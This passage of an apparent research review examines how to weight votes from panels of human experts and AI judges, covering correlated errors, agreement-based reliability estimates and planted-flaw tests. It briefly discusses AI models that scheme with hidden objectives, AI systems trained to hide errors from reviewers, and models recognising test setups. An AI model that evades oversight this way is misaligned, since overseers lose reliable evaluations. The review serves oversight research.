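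Kohli repeated the test on a second collection of sentence pairs (SNLI), on a set of questions about which of two hypotheses better explains some observations (AlphaNLI), and on pairs of chatbot answers (RewardBench). The effective number of votes stayed between 2.0 and 2.5. These are the percentages of correct verdicts:

| Question set | Best single judge | Equal votes | Accuracy weights | Correlation-based weights | Prediction for nine independent judges |
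|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 71.8 | 72.0 | 72.2 | 72.4 | 94.0 |
| SNLI | 84.2 | 77.7 | 77.7 | 78.4 | 91.7 |
| AlphaNLI | 91.2 | 88.7 | 88.7 | 86.2 | 96.3 |
| RewardBench | 95.5 | 92.7 | 92.7 | 94.1 | 99.5 |

Weighting the judges by accuracy gained 0.2 points on MNLI and nothing on the other datasets. Kohli concludes that the problem is the correlation between judges, not the method of combining their votes.

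That is only part of the explanation, because these weights were hardly different from equal ones. The judges were so close in accuracy on MNLI that the best counted for only 1.1 times as much as the worst. No four judges could outvote the other five, so the weights could change a verdict only by breaking ties, and there were 11 ties in 1,000 items. The gain of 0.2 points came from breaking about two more of those ties correctly. Log-odds weights would have been less even, but they too would almost never have let four of these judges outvote five.

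The first column shows that much better weights existed. On SNLI, giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 all the weight would have been 6.5 points better than equal votes. Identifying the best judge requires known answers, but a lead that large over 1,000 questions is not luck. But on MNLI, the same choice would have been 3.7 points worse than equal votes. Equal votes did nearly as well as accuracy weights in this study, but they were not close to the best possible result.

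Using judges from different companies helped little. Pairs from the same company had an average error correlation only 0.05 higher than pairs from different companies, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each company lowered the effective number of votes to 1.93, and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Some correlation is unavoidable because some items are hard for everyone, but differences in difficulty, measured by how much human annotators disagreed, explained only about 7% of the shortfall on MNLI.

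Human panels may be less affected. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on the first three question sets. The comparison with AI judges is rough, because this estimate treats annotators as interchangeable and the annotators' own majority defined the right answers.

### Other panels of AI judges

Other studies find the same problem to varying degrees. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open-weight models acting as judges had an average error correlation of 0.206, so together they were worth only 3.51 independent votes. Neither model family nor prompt style fully explained their shared errors. Someone who treated the ten votes as independent would understate the variance of the average vote by a factor of about 2.85, and might then mistake noise for a real difference between two AI systems.

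Asking one model the same question several times is the weakest kind of panel. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested this on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers designed to mislead judges. With one, three and five votes from a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy was 46.3%, 47.5% and 48.2%, differences well within the margin of error. Errors across repeated votes had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models, which makes five votes equivalent to at most 1.05 independent votes. For the MiniMax models, the correlations were 0.66 to 0.71, so five votes were equivalent to about 1.3 independent votes.

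Yang and colleagues also tested whether the correlation explained the lack of improvement. On LLMBar, predictions that assumed independent votes were typically off by 7.8 percentage points, while predictions that allowed for the measured correlation were off by 0.8. Panels that mixed models from different families also did worse than would be expected if their votes were independent.

Some panels of AI models are more sensitive to weights. In *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026), a majority vote among language models was right 63.0% of the time, while a vote with weights fitted to known answers was right 76.2% of the time on questions held back for testing. A similar set of weights raised accuracy from 6% to 56% on questions where the correct answer was not the single most popular one. Weights can improve accuracy a great deal when a minority of the panel is regularly right where the majority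 is wrong.

### Weights that allow for shared errors

If shared errors are the problem, one remedy is to give less weight to overseers who duplicate each other. Kohli's panel shows why this could work. Gemini 2.5 Pro was about as accurate as the average judge, but removing it raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points because its errors overlapped heavily with those of Claude and GPT-4o. Llama 4 Scout was slightly less accurate than Gemini, but removing it did not improve the panel's accuracy because its errors overlapped less with those of the other judges.

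For forecasts, the weights with the lowest error variance are

$$w^* = \frac{\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}}{\mathbf{1}^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is a table of every forecaster's error variance and every pair's covariance, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. If the errors are uncorrelated, this reduces to weighting each forecaster by the inverse of their error variance. If the table is exactly right, no other weights that add up to 1 do better.

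The table of error variances and covariances is hard to estimate accurately, because nine overseers have 9 variances and 36 covariances. High correlations make this harder, because the best weights then depend on small differences between forecasters who mostly agree. For example, two equally good forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 should each get a weight of 0.5. But when the weights are estimated from 30 test questions and take the correlation into account, they have a standard deviation of about 0.27, so one forecaster could easily get three quarters of the weight by chance. Inverse-variance weights, which ignore the correlation, have a standard deviation of only about 0.05.

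Correlation-based weights can also be negative. Claeskens and colleagues show that with two forecasters this happens when the correlation is higher than the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger one. Suppose that the errors have standard deviations of 1 and 1.5 and a correlation of 0.9. The worse forecaster's error is then mostly an exaggerated version of the better one's, so subtracting some of the worse forecast cancels part of the error they share. The best weights are 1.64 and −0.64. This works very well until the correlation changes:

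| Weights | Error variance if the correlation stays at 0.9 | Error variance if it falls to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.49 | 1.19 |
| Inverse variance | 1.27 | 1.01 |
| Better forecaster only | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Correlation-based | 0.78 | 2.03 |

The correlation-based weights are the best of the four in the first column and by far the worst in the second. An organiser who calculates them from easy test questions and applies them to hard real ones is assuming that the overseers' errors overlap to the same degree on both.

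Kohli's results fit this pattern. Correlation-based weights beat equal votes by 0.4 to 1.4 points on three question sets, but did 2.5 points worse on AlphaNLI, even though the weights came from the same kind of question. Smith and Wallis recommend ignoring the correlations when estimating weights, and their simulations support this. The advice is sound for small samples, but less obviously right for AI judges that can answer thousands of test questions. For them, the larger risk is that the real work differs from the test.

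### When people share influence too equally

People who settle disagreements by talking can make the opposite mistake and treat each other as equals despite good evidence that they aren't. Mahmoodi, Bang and colleagues tested this with pairs of people in Denmark, Iran and China in *Equality bias impairs collective decision-making across cultures* (2015). On each trial, both people saw two brief displays, and each said which one had contained a faint target and how sure they were. If they disagreed, one of them, chosen at random, made the final decision for both.

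*Assumptions of equality lead to poorer group decisions* (Medical Xpress, 2015) describes a study of 98 men in which each pair did 256 trials. The more competent partners were right about 70% of the time, but when they had the final say, they went with the other person more than 40% of the time. The less competent partners were right about 30% of the time, but they deferred on only about half of the disagreements.

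The researchers' benchmark was that the better partner should give way 30% of the time. This makes sense only if partners can tell from each other's confidence which disagreements they are likely to be wrong about. A better partner who gave way at random 30% of the time would be right on 58% of the disagreements, compared with 70% for one who never gave way. Whether the better partner should have given way 30% of the time or never, the pairs shared influence too equally.

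The bias persisted when the researchers showed both partners how well each was doing, when they secretly made the task harder for the weaker partner to widen the gap, and when they paid for correct joint decisions. Estimation error does little to justify the bias, because after 256 trials a competence gap like the one between the specialist and a generalist would be more than three and a half standard errors wide.

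Bahador Bahrami, the study's senior author, suggests that people may share decisions to avoid sole responsibility for errors, or to avoid excluding the other person. The review *Making better decisions in groups* adds that equal treatment may help avoid conflict. These motives are reasonable in a group that has to keep working together, but they have little to do with who is right.

Equal votes are a bigger disadvantage in a pair than on a larger panel. Two people with equal votes tie whenever they disagree, so the outcome depends on how they break the tie. On a panel of five, the other three members' votes settle most disagreements between any two.

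The experiment used a simple visual task, so its result may not apply as well to reviewing a proof, where reviewers can show each other the faulty step. Still, it suggests that organisers can't rely on showing everyone the scores to give a discussion panel's best members more influence. They may have to collect separate judgments and weight them by formula.

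## Do credentials or test scores predict judgment where answers cannot be checked?

Test scores predict judgment on uncheckable items only as far as the test resembles the real work. Credentials and reputation have mostly been weak predictors when researchers compared them with known answers. An organiser has to rely on such indirect evidence because performance weighting has a circle in it:

1. To weight overseers by performance, an organiser needs a score for each of them.
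2. Scores require items whose correct answers the organiser knows or will learn.
3. Organisers most need a panel for items whose correct answers nobody knows or will learn in time.
4. So the weights for those items have to come from other items, or from something other than performance.

Research on expert judgment usually assumes that the answers are unknown. Colson and Cooke point out that analysts need experts because they rarely get to observe the quantities they ask about. But some answers arrive years later, and an organiser may be able to check one item in fifty fully. The argument shows only that performance weights depend on an assumption, not that they are wrong.

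### Assuming that the ranking carries over

When answers cannot be checked, the usual approach is to score overseers on questions that can be checked and assume that those who do best on these also do best on the rest. Cooke, ElSaadany and Huang (2008), in *On the performance of social network and likelihood-based expert weighting schemes*, call this a fundamental assumption of the classical model.

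The assumption holds only if the test calls on the same skill as the real work. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, therefore advise against almanac questions such as the population of Venice. *Fifteen years of expert judgement at TUDelft* describes a stricter standard, that test quantities closely resemble the real ones. Test items should also be about as hard as real items and indistinguishable from them, so that overseers can't save their best effort for the test. Whoever picks the questions also picks which skill counts, and a later section discusses the fairness issues this raises.

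Difficulty alone can reverse a ranking. Suppose two reviewers check AI-written proofs. One reads every line and catches nearly all the slips in algebra, which are what usually goes wrong in easy proofs. The other misses more slips but knows which arguments tend to fail in this field. On a panel of two, any unequal weights let the higher-weighted reviewer settle every disagreement, so the results are:

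| | Easy proofs | Hard proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Line-by-line reviewer alone | 95% | 55% |
| Field specialist alone | 88% | 70% |
| Equal votes, with ties broken at random | 91.5% | 62.5% |
| Weights set on easy proofs | 95% | 55% |
| Weights set on hard proofs | 88% | 70% |

An organiser who tests both reviewers on easy proofs and then uses the resulting weights on hard ones does worse than one who gives them equal votes. A longer test of the same kind would only make the organiser more confident in the wrong ranking. Adding some hard proofs may not be enough, because the line-by-line reviewer still scores higher until about 32% of the test proofs are hard. Real models also swap ranks, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-32B did between the two collections of sentence pairs.

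### Has the ranking carried over in practice?

The direct test is to wait for the real answers and check whether the high scorers did better on those too. The cross-validation studies instead split the test questions, which Experts in Uncertainty's *Validation and Expert Judgement* treats as the fallback when the real answers never become available.

Direct tests are scarce. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) mentions that the real quantities later became known in a few studies, but doesn't report how the weights performed on them. The COVID-19 test described earlier had too few real outcomes to settle the question. The success of the forecasting tournament's top groups is weak but encouraging evidence that rankings carry over between similar questions a year apart, though we can infer little from it about other kinds of questions.

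Weather suits such tests because the answers come quickly. In TU Delft's *Experts in Dutch weather*, five master's students answered ten test questions and five real ones in December 2015. Five real questions are far too few to show whether the students' ranking on the test questions carried over.

Using scores on some test questions to predict scores on the others is easier than predicting judgment where answers cannot be checked, since both sets of test questions come from the same organiser and cover the same subject. Even so, according to Cooke, Eggstaff's team found that scores from a few questions did not predict scores on the larger set, although performance weighting still beat equal weighting overall. In a study called Fistula, all eight experts did poorly on the full set of ten questions. Weights based on one or two of those questions beat equal weights in only 21 of 55 trials,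 perhaps because one expert did well on those questions, received most of the weight and then did worse on the rest.

### Planted flaws and late answers

An organiser can test overseers by inserting a flaw into sound work and mixing the result in with their other work. If the flaw is well hidden, overseers won't recognise the test. This method also tests the right task, which is finding flaws in real work.

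The organiser should also include items without errors. *Don't overthink it*, a study of how people find errors in diagrams of business processes, found that high-performing experts did not spot errors more often than weaker ones, but were better at recognising diagrams that had none. A test with only flawed diagrams would not have measured this skill.

Planted flaws also include only those that somebody thought to plant. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) propose a tougher version for AI-written research, in which one team prompts an AI to hide errors in a collection of papers and another team uses AI to help look for them. This would show which kinds of error escape detection. But AI overseers may notice clues that humans miss. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a research agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals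 the purpose of the test to the model being tested. They add that models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from subtle signs, which could also give away a planted flaw.

Scoring experts once the real answers are known avoids artificial items, but the wait can be very long. In the 1990s, a European and American project on nuclear accidents asked ten experts about late health effects and planned to score them on new data about survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. More than a decade later, Cooke and colleagues reported that a change in the data format had complicated the analysis, which was still unfinished. By the time such scores arrive, experts may have retired, and a company may have replaced its AI overseers several times.

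### Experts who can only rule answers out

A cardiologist may be unable to diagnose a patient but still be sure that the problem isn't the heart. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, use this kind of knowledge to measure an AI system's accuracy on questions that no single expert can answer. The method works like this:

1. Take a multiple-choice question with $K$ options, each from a different specialist's field. Pick one specialist at random and ask whether the answer is the option from their field.
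2. If the specialist says yes, the organiser has the full answer. If the specialist says no, the organiser knows one wrong option.
3. Over many questions with one known wrong option, find the share $q$ on which the AI system avoided that option.
4. Since the specialists are picked at random, a wrong answer from the AI matches the known wrong option one time in $K-1$. If $A$ is the system's accuracy, then $1-q = (1-A)/(K-1)$, which gives

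$$A = (K-1)\,q - (K-2)$$

With four options, a system that avoids the known wrong option 92% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.92 − 2 = 76%.

Each "no" carries less information than a full answer. With four options and 76% accuracy, about 3.6 "no" answers are as precise as one full answer. With 16 options and 20% accuracy, it takes 71. The experiments show the same pattern. On medical exam questions, accuracy estimates from 300 known wrong options averaged 92.7%, matching the full answer key. On a small set of Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, the estimate was 10.8%, compared with 19.4% from full answers. Its standard deviation was about 16 points.

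Yin and colleagues generated the specialists' replies from the answer key, so their specialists never made the mistakes that real ones would. In the four-option example, if specialists wrongly said no to one in ten cases in their own field, the estimate would fall from 76% to about 69%. The method therefore still trusts experts because of their credentials, though only on a narrow question where this is fairly reasonable.

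It also scores the AI system rather than the overseers. An organiser could use it to score AI overseers who choose among several options, but not those who give accept-or-reject verdicts, because ruling out one of two options already reveals the answer.

### Judgments with no checkable counterpart

Bowkis and colleagues of the UK's AI Security Institute describe judgments that none of these methods cover. They consider a plan in which AI agents research whether the next AI model is safe. The research ends in an overall estimate of the chance that the model is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden objective. Two of the judgments behind that estimate are especially hard to check.

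One question whose answer can't be checked is how well a test result reflects the model's real behaviour. Researchers can't safely put a powerful AI where it could do serious harm and watch what it does, so they run honesty tests or examine its internal workings, and someone has to judge what the results mean. An organiser could score overseers on how well they predict the results of honesty tests, but if those tests don't measure honesty, a high score doesn't show that an overseer can recognise it. Bowkis and colleagues make the general point that nobody can directly measure whether skill carries over to a task unless they can evaluate performance on it.

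The other is how to combine evidence that shares assumptions. Suppose the odds that a new model is scheming start out even, and ten papers each find results that are twice as likely if it is not. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become 1,024 to 1, which puts the chance of scheming at about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how AI models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers provide no evidence either way. The chance of scheming is then about 5%, roughly fifty times higher, even if no paper makes any other mistake.

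Scientists have often made poor judgments of this kind and corrected them later. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in an invisible medium that carried light until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI safety can't count on such corrections, because people might release a dangerous model before anyone finds the error.

Training can also make the real work less like the test. An AI system trained to win human approval learns to avoid the errors that reviewers notice, so the remaining errors are mostly ones they miss. In the example of the two proof reviewers, more of the real proofs would fall in the hard column, while the test stayed easy.

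Bowkis and colleagues suggest some stand-ins, such as tasks that only specialists can judge, or completed research that is too recent for an AI model to have seen in training. Researchers could also test how well AI agents predict sets of related events, which would check fairly directly how well they combine evidence. These stand-ins are less useful for judging what safety tests mean, because the cases with known answers come from weaker models than the one under review. The paper makes an argument and reports no experiment, so it doesn't measure how quickly an overseer's ranking becomes unreliable as models improve.

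### Seniority and status

Without a relevant track record, organisers usually rely on reputation. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested whether reputation predicts performance with 123 experts at six workshops in Australia and New Zealand, on subjects from public health to frog biology. After brief introductions, the experts privately rated how well they expected each person, including themselves, to do on a scale from 0 to 10. They then answered five to ten factual questions, discussed the answers as a group and answered again.

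The experts agreed closely about who would do well. Self-ratings correlated with peer ratings at 0.68 to 0.94, even at workshops where most people had just met. Peer ratings also rose with years of experience. But peer ratings did not correlate significantly with error, either before discussion (−0.39 to 0.22) or after it (−0.47 to 0.12). A negative correlation means that higher-rated experts were closer to the truth.

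Status may still predict accuracy, since each workshop had too few experts and questions to reveal anything but a strong relationship. Pooling all six gives a correlation of about −0.18 after discussion, just short of the usual threshold for significance. Higher-status experts may therefore be slightly better, but status would explain only about 3% of the variation in measured accuracy. In five of the six workshops, the group's average after discussion was about as good as, or better than, the initial answers of its most highly regarded member.

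Other studies give mixed results. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* found no clear difference in performance by title, age or type of employer among 76 participants in a study of the Great Barrier Reef, but those who had published at least one report or paper were better calibrated. *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* found that researchers' forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.61 in their own specialty and 0.52 outside it, where lower is better. The difference could be due to chance, but specialists were also more optimistic about work in their own area. *The Scientific Basis and Advantage of Human Experiential Assessment* found that people with longer careers graded medicinal herbs more accurately, while their education made no clear difference.

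Burgman and colleagues note that experience has improved judgment in fields like weather forecasting, where people soon find out whether they were right. Where nobody learns the right answers, organisers can't score experts and experts can't learn from their mistakes. Seniority is therefore probably least informative on the questions where organisers would most like to use it in place of scores.

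### Citations

Citations are a more objective measure of reputation. Cooke and colleagues used them to weight experts on seven panels from the nuclear accident project. An expert's weight depended on how many papers by other panel members cited that expert, not counting self-citations. The table compares the panels' combined scores:

| Panel | Equal weights | Citation weights | Performance weights |
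|---|---|---|---|
| Early health effects | 0.015 | 0.0005 | 0.169 |
| Internal radiation dose | 0.058 | 0.043 | 0.644 |
| Soil and plants | Near 0 | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Animals | 0.199 | 0.285 | 0.840 |
| Wet deposition | 0.002 | 0.089 | 0.103 |
| Dry deposition | 0.0003 | 0.061 | 0.118 |
| Atmospheric dispersion | 0.064 | 0.124 | 0.382 |

Citation weights clearly beat equal weights on four panels. That comparison is fair because neither method used the test questions to set its weights. Performance weights were set using the test questions, so part of their lead comes from being tested on the same data.

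Weighting experts by citations cut the early health panel's statistical accuracy from 0.092 to 0.002, and the most cited experts on that panel tended to be the worst performers. On the animal and dispersion panels, however, the rankings by citations and by performance agreed well. Without test questions, an organiser could not have known whether citations tracked performance on their panel. Citations also favour older scientists, who have had longer to collect them.

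### Reasoning and engagement

Overseers' behaviour during the task might predict their judgment better than their careers do. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared 21 ways of combining probabilities, many of which gave more weight to people who showed some sign of good judgment. These signs included giving more distinct reasons, writing longer comments, changing an estimate after discussion, stating narrower ranges and doing well on a quiz about statistics and research methods.

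Only one dataset could be used to test all 21 methods. It came from a two-day workshop in 2019, where mostly junior researchers estimated whether 25 social science findings had held up when other scientists repeated the studies. The outcomes were already known. The methods' average Brier scores ranged only from 0.11 to 0.15. On two sets of geopolitical forecasts, where fewer methods could be used, they ranged from 0.09 to 0.10 and from 0.06 to 0.08.

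Most methods did better than a plain average, but the most consistently successful one gave everyone equal weight, regardless of any signs of good judgment, and then pushed the average away from 50%. On the workshop questions, this turned a group average of 70% into 94%. The push helped because the plain average was on the right side of 50% more than 84% of the time. With a panel that was often wrong, it would make the forecasts less accurate. Hanea and colleagues also tuned the size of the push to the known outcomes, which an organiser with no answers couldn't do.

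Weighting participants by the reasons they gave did poorly on the Brier score, even though those who gave more reasons tended to be more accurate. This is possibly because people discussed the questions face to face and didn't always write down their reasoning. Quiz scores had a weak but significant correlation with accuracy. Four of the five methods with the best Brier scores used the width of people's ranges, but the differences were small. Hanea and colleagues conclude that it is "not clear" whether weighting by these measures is worthwhile.

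The number of reasons given and the length of comments would probably be even less reliable signs of good judgment in AI overseers than in human ones. A language model can easily produce any number of reasons and comments of any length, and it would soon produce more reasons and longer comments if developers rewarded it for them.

### Judges who rate the experts

An organiser could instead ask other people or AI models to rate the overseers. Abramowitz and Mattei (2022), in *Distributed Weighting of Experts*, model a judge who never learns the right answers and rates each expert by how often the two of them agree. If the judge's competence is $j$ and the expert's is $p$, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

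$$r = jp + (1-j)(1-p)$$

because they are either both right or both wrong. The judge treats $r$ as the expert's competence and uses it to calculate a log-odds weight.

In one example, five experts are right 60%, 60%, 60%, 70% and 90% of the time. Giving them equal votes produces the right answer 82% of the time, and the best rule, which lets the strongest expert decide alone, does so 90% of the time. Weighting the experts by how often they agree with a judge who is right only 60% of the time produces the right answer 89.8% of the time. This works because the judge's errors pull every expert's rating towards 50% but leave the experts in the right order.

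The result assumes that the judge knows the agreement rates exactly. This judge would agree with the best expert 58% of the time and with the weakest ones 52% of the time, a gap that would equal two standard errors only after more than 400 shared items. The judge also has to be better than chance. A judge who is right 40% of the time would give the best experts the most negative weights, and the panel would be right only about 10% of the time.

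Abramowitz and Mattei also prove that several imperfect judges can together produce the best possible weights, provided their errors cancel out so that the geometric mean of their estimates of each expert's odds of being right equals the true odds. But judges who rely on agreement can't meet this condition unless they are perfect or the expert performs exactly at chance. Imperfect judges who are better than chance all rate good experts too low, so averaging their ratings doesn't correct the error. In the simulations, the averaged ratings still often came close to the best weights.

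Rating experts by how often judges agree with them raises the same problem for the judges, since someone still has to know that the judges are better than chance on the items in question. It also depends on the judges and experts making independent errors. A judge who shares an expert's misconceptions will agree with that expert more often and so give them a higher weight.

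## Can agreement among overseers show who is reliable?

Agreement among overseers can show who is reliable even when none of the correct answers are known, but only if the overseers make mistakes independently and most of them are better than chance. Good overseers then agree with each other because they are right, while poor ones are wrong on different items. If some overseers share errors, those errors also make them agree, so judging by agreement can mistake them for the best members of the panel.

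Abramowitz and Mattei's judge also rated experts by agreement, but someone had to know that the judge was competent. The methods in this section compare the overseers only with each other.

### Three overseers and no answer key

Suppose overseers A, B and C accept or reject an AI system's outputs and are right 90%, 70% and 60% of the time. The organiser knows neither these figures nor the correct verdicts, but can count how often two overseers agree. Two overseers agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, A and B agree on 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 66%, of the items, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 54%.

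The organiser can work backwards from these three rates:

1. Define an overseer's edge as $e = 2p - 1$, where $p$ is their competence. A coin toss has an edge of 0 and a perfect overseer has an edge of 1.
2. Convert each agreement rate $r$ in the same way, to $2r - 1$. This gives 0.32 for A and B, 0.16 for A and C, and 0.08 for B and C. If the overseers are independent, each of these numbers is the product of the two overseers' edges.
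3. To find A's edge, multiply the two numbers that involve A and divide by the one that doesn't. The edges of B and C cancel, which leaves the square of A's edge:

$$e_A = \sqrt{\frac{0.32 \times 0.16}{0.08}} = 0.8$$

A's edge of 0.8 means a competence of 0.9. The same calculation gives edges of 0.4 for B and 0.2 for C, so their competences are 0.7 and 0.6. With log-odds weights, A outweighs the other two together, so the panel is right 90% of the time, compared with 83.4% for equal votes.

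Estimating reliability from agreement takes many items. B and C agree only four percentage points more often than they would by chance, and it takes about 620 items for that gap to equal two standard errors. AI overseers can easily judge that many, since the items don't need known answers, but a human panel rarely could.

The square root also has a negative solution. Competences of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4 produce the same agreement rates as 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, because overseers who are usually wrong agree with each other as often as overseers who are usually right. More votes can't settle which solution is true, so the organiser has to make an assumption, normally that most of the overseers do better than chance. This is safe for most routine work, but not all work. For example, the smallest model that Yang and colleagues tested on deliberately misleading answers was right less than half the time.

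### When two overseers share errors

Now suppose that B and C learned from the same material and tend to make the same mistakes. They are still right 70% and 60% of the time, but they agree on 75% of the items instead of 54%. A's errors are still independent of theirs, so the other two agreement rates stay the same. The formula then gives:

| Overseer | True competence | Estimate if all errors are independent | Estimate if B and C share errors |
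|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

A, the best overseer, now appears to be the worst. B gets an infinite weight and decides every item, so the panel is right 70% of the time. With equal votes it would be right 75% of the time, and A alone would be right 90% of the time.

The errors of B and C have a correlation of about 0.47 in this example, well within the range of 0.16 to 0.60 that Kohli found between pairs of AI judges. A much weaker correlation is enough to put the overseers in the wrong order. Whether A or B looks better depends only on which of them agrees more often with C. A agrees with C on 58% of the items, so B looks better than A if it agrees with C on more than 58%, which takes an error correlation of only about 0.09.

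The three agreement rates can't be used to detect the mistake, because the wrong competences fit them perfectly. A fourth overseer would help, because four overseers have six agreement rates and only four competences to explain them, so shared errors may show up as a poor fit. Testing the overseers on a few known answers would help more. B's estimated competence of 1.00 means that B never errs, so a single planted flaw that B missed would refute it.

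### The Dawid and Skene model

For larger panels, researchers usually use a method that the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979. It treats the correct answer to every item as unknown and estimates the answers and the overseers' competences together. The simplest version, with one competence per overseer, works like this:

1. Guess a competence for each overseer, such as 0.6.
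2. For each item, use these competences and Bayes' rule to calculate how likely each answer is to be correct. This is the calculation behind the log-odds weights.
3. Set each overseer's new competence to the average probability that their answers were correct.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose again that A, B and C make independent errors. If each starts with an estimated competence of 0.6, a unanimous verdict has a 77% chance of being right and a two-to-one verdict has a 60% chance. A is in the minority on 15% of the items, B on 19% and C on 27%, so the first round gives estimates of 0.637, 0.629 and 0.613. A's votes now count slightly more, which changes the probabilities in the next round. Given enough items, the estimates move apart over successive rounds until they reach 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6. Starting at 0.4 leads to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4 instead, so choosing to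 start at 0.6 assumes that the overseers beat chance.

Dawid and Skene's full model gives each overseer a separate error rate for each possible correct answer. Two overseers who accept nearly everything will nearly always agree, and the simple version would therefore rate them as reliable. The full version can detect that they accept flawed outputs as readily as sound ones, which makes their votes uninformative. But both versions assume that, for a given correct answer, overseers make mistakes independently of each other.

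### Label-free juries

*A Jury, Not an Electorate*, from October 2026, tested the simple version on nine small language models, none with more than 3 billion parameters. The models answered 1,560 questions, mostly multiple-choice, and their individual accuracy ranged from 24% to 75%. The researchers estimated each model's competence from half of the questions, without using the correct answers, and tested the resulting weights on the other half. They averaged the results over ten such splits.

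They tried two ways of counting each model's opinion. One used a single answer per model. The other sampled eight answers per model and split the model's vote among them, so that a hesitant model could support several options. These are the percentages of correct verdicts:

| What the panel combined | Equal weights | Weights from agreement | Weights from known answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer per model | 63.0 | 72.3 | 73.0 |
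| Eight sampled answers per model | 71.4 | 76.9 | 76.2 |

With eight sampled answers, weights based on agreement scored 5.5 points higher than equal weights. They did about as well as weights based on known answers, with the difference falling within the margin of error.

The weights helped mostly by reducing the influence of weak models. The weighted panel beat the best single model, which was right 75.0% of the time, by only about two percentage points. Most of that lead came from school-level maths problems, where a different model was the strongest. An organiser who knew which model was best could have got most of the benefit by using it alone, but without known correct answers, they had to identify it from agreement among the models.

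The reversed solution was also a problem in practice. With one answer per model, the reversed competences fitted the votes better than the good ones in all ten splits, even though they made the panel right only about 9% of the time. The procedure found the good ones because it started at 0.6. When the researchers started it at 0.3, it reached the reversed solution every time.

Small panels were especially prone to failure. When the researchers treated a model's eight answers as one piece of evidence instead of eight, 58 of the 84 possible three-model panels collapsed, with an average accuracy of 15.8%. Checking how often a panel chose the most popular answer caught most of these failures without any known answers. In one split, the collapsed panels chose it on only 17% of the questions, compared with 67% for the others. This check assumes that the majority is usually right, so it would raise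 a false alarm if the majority were usually wrong. Counting the eight answers separately avoided the collapse on every panel, as long as the procedure started at 0.6.

The panel's average confidence in its verdicts was also far too high, at 99.1%, when only 76.9% of them were right. An organiser who sent a human only the items the panel was unsure about would therefore send hardly any of the errors.

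### Ratings and comparisons

Overseers often rate outputs on a scale instead of choosing an answer. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) estimates judges' reliability from such ratings with item response theory, a family of models best known from exam scoring. The model assigns each item a hidden quality and each judge a sensitivity, which is how sharply their ratings rise with quality, and a set of thresholds that describe how lenient they are. On a five-point scale this takes five numbers per judge, while the full Dawid and Skene model needs a table of 25, so *AGORA* should do better when there are few items.

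Ahn tested it on a panel of one leading proprietary model and four open-weight ones. The table shows how well the combined ratings matched the order in which humans ranked the items, where 1 is a perfect match:

| Items rated | Equal average | Dawid and Skene | AGORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 news summaries | 0.521 | 0.555 | 0.556 |
| 50 of the summaries | 0.526 | 0.529 | 0.550 |
| 360 dialogue responses | 0.672 | 0.695 | 0.705 |
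| 50 of the responses | 0.668 | 0.678 | 0.696 |
| 19,725 translations | 0.416 | 0.423 | 0.426 |
| 50 of the translations | 0.402 | 0.399 | 0.409 |

AGORA had the best result in every row, but Ahn had deliberately chosen judges of uneven quality. On 30 panels drawn at random from a pool of 14 models, with 50 items each, its gain over the equal average was only 0.008 for summaries, 0.003 for dialogue and nothing for translations.

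An organiser can estimate in advance whether weights are worth using. Ahn measures how closely each judge's ratings follow those of the other judges, then how much this varies across the panel. On another 60 random panels, the gain from AGORA tended to be larger when this variation was larger, with correlations of 0.73 for summaries and 0.61 for dialogue. Closer agreement with the panel doesn't show that a judge is right.

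AGORA requires every judge's sensitivity to be positive, so it can ignore a bad judge's ratings but never reverse them. This rules out the reversed solution by assuming that no judge tends to prefer worse outputs.

When judges compare outputs in pairs, their consistency is another clue to their reliability. A judge who prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X must be wrong at least once. *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) estimates a ranking of the outputs and each AI judge's reliability together, using only the comparisons. The method beat plain averaging, and its reliability estimates closely tracked how rarely each judge's preferences formed such a loop. But a consistent judge can still be unreliable, for example by always preferring the longer answer.

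### Why nine frontier judges gained nothing

Kohli also tried the Dawid and Skene method, on the nine AI judges whose votes were worth only about two independent ones. The results were much worse than for the nine small models:

| Panel, with one answer per model | Accuracy of each model | Equal votes | Weights from agreement | Weights from known answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine small models | 24–75% | 63.0% | 72.3% | 73.0% |
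| Nine frontier judges (MNLI) | 64–72% | 72.0% | 70.7% | 72.2% |

On Kohli's other three question sets, the method gained 0.8 points once and made almost no difference twice.

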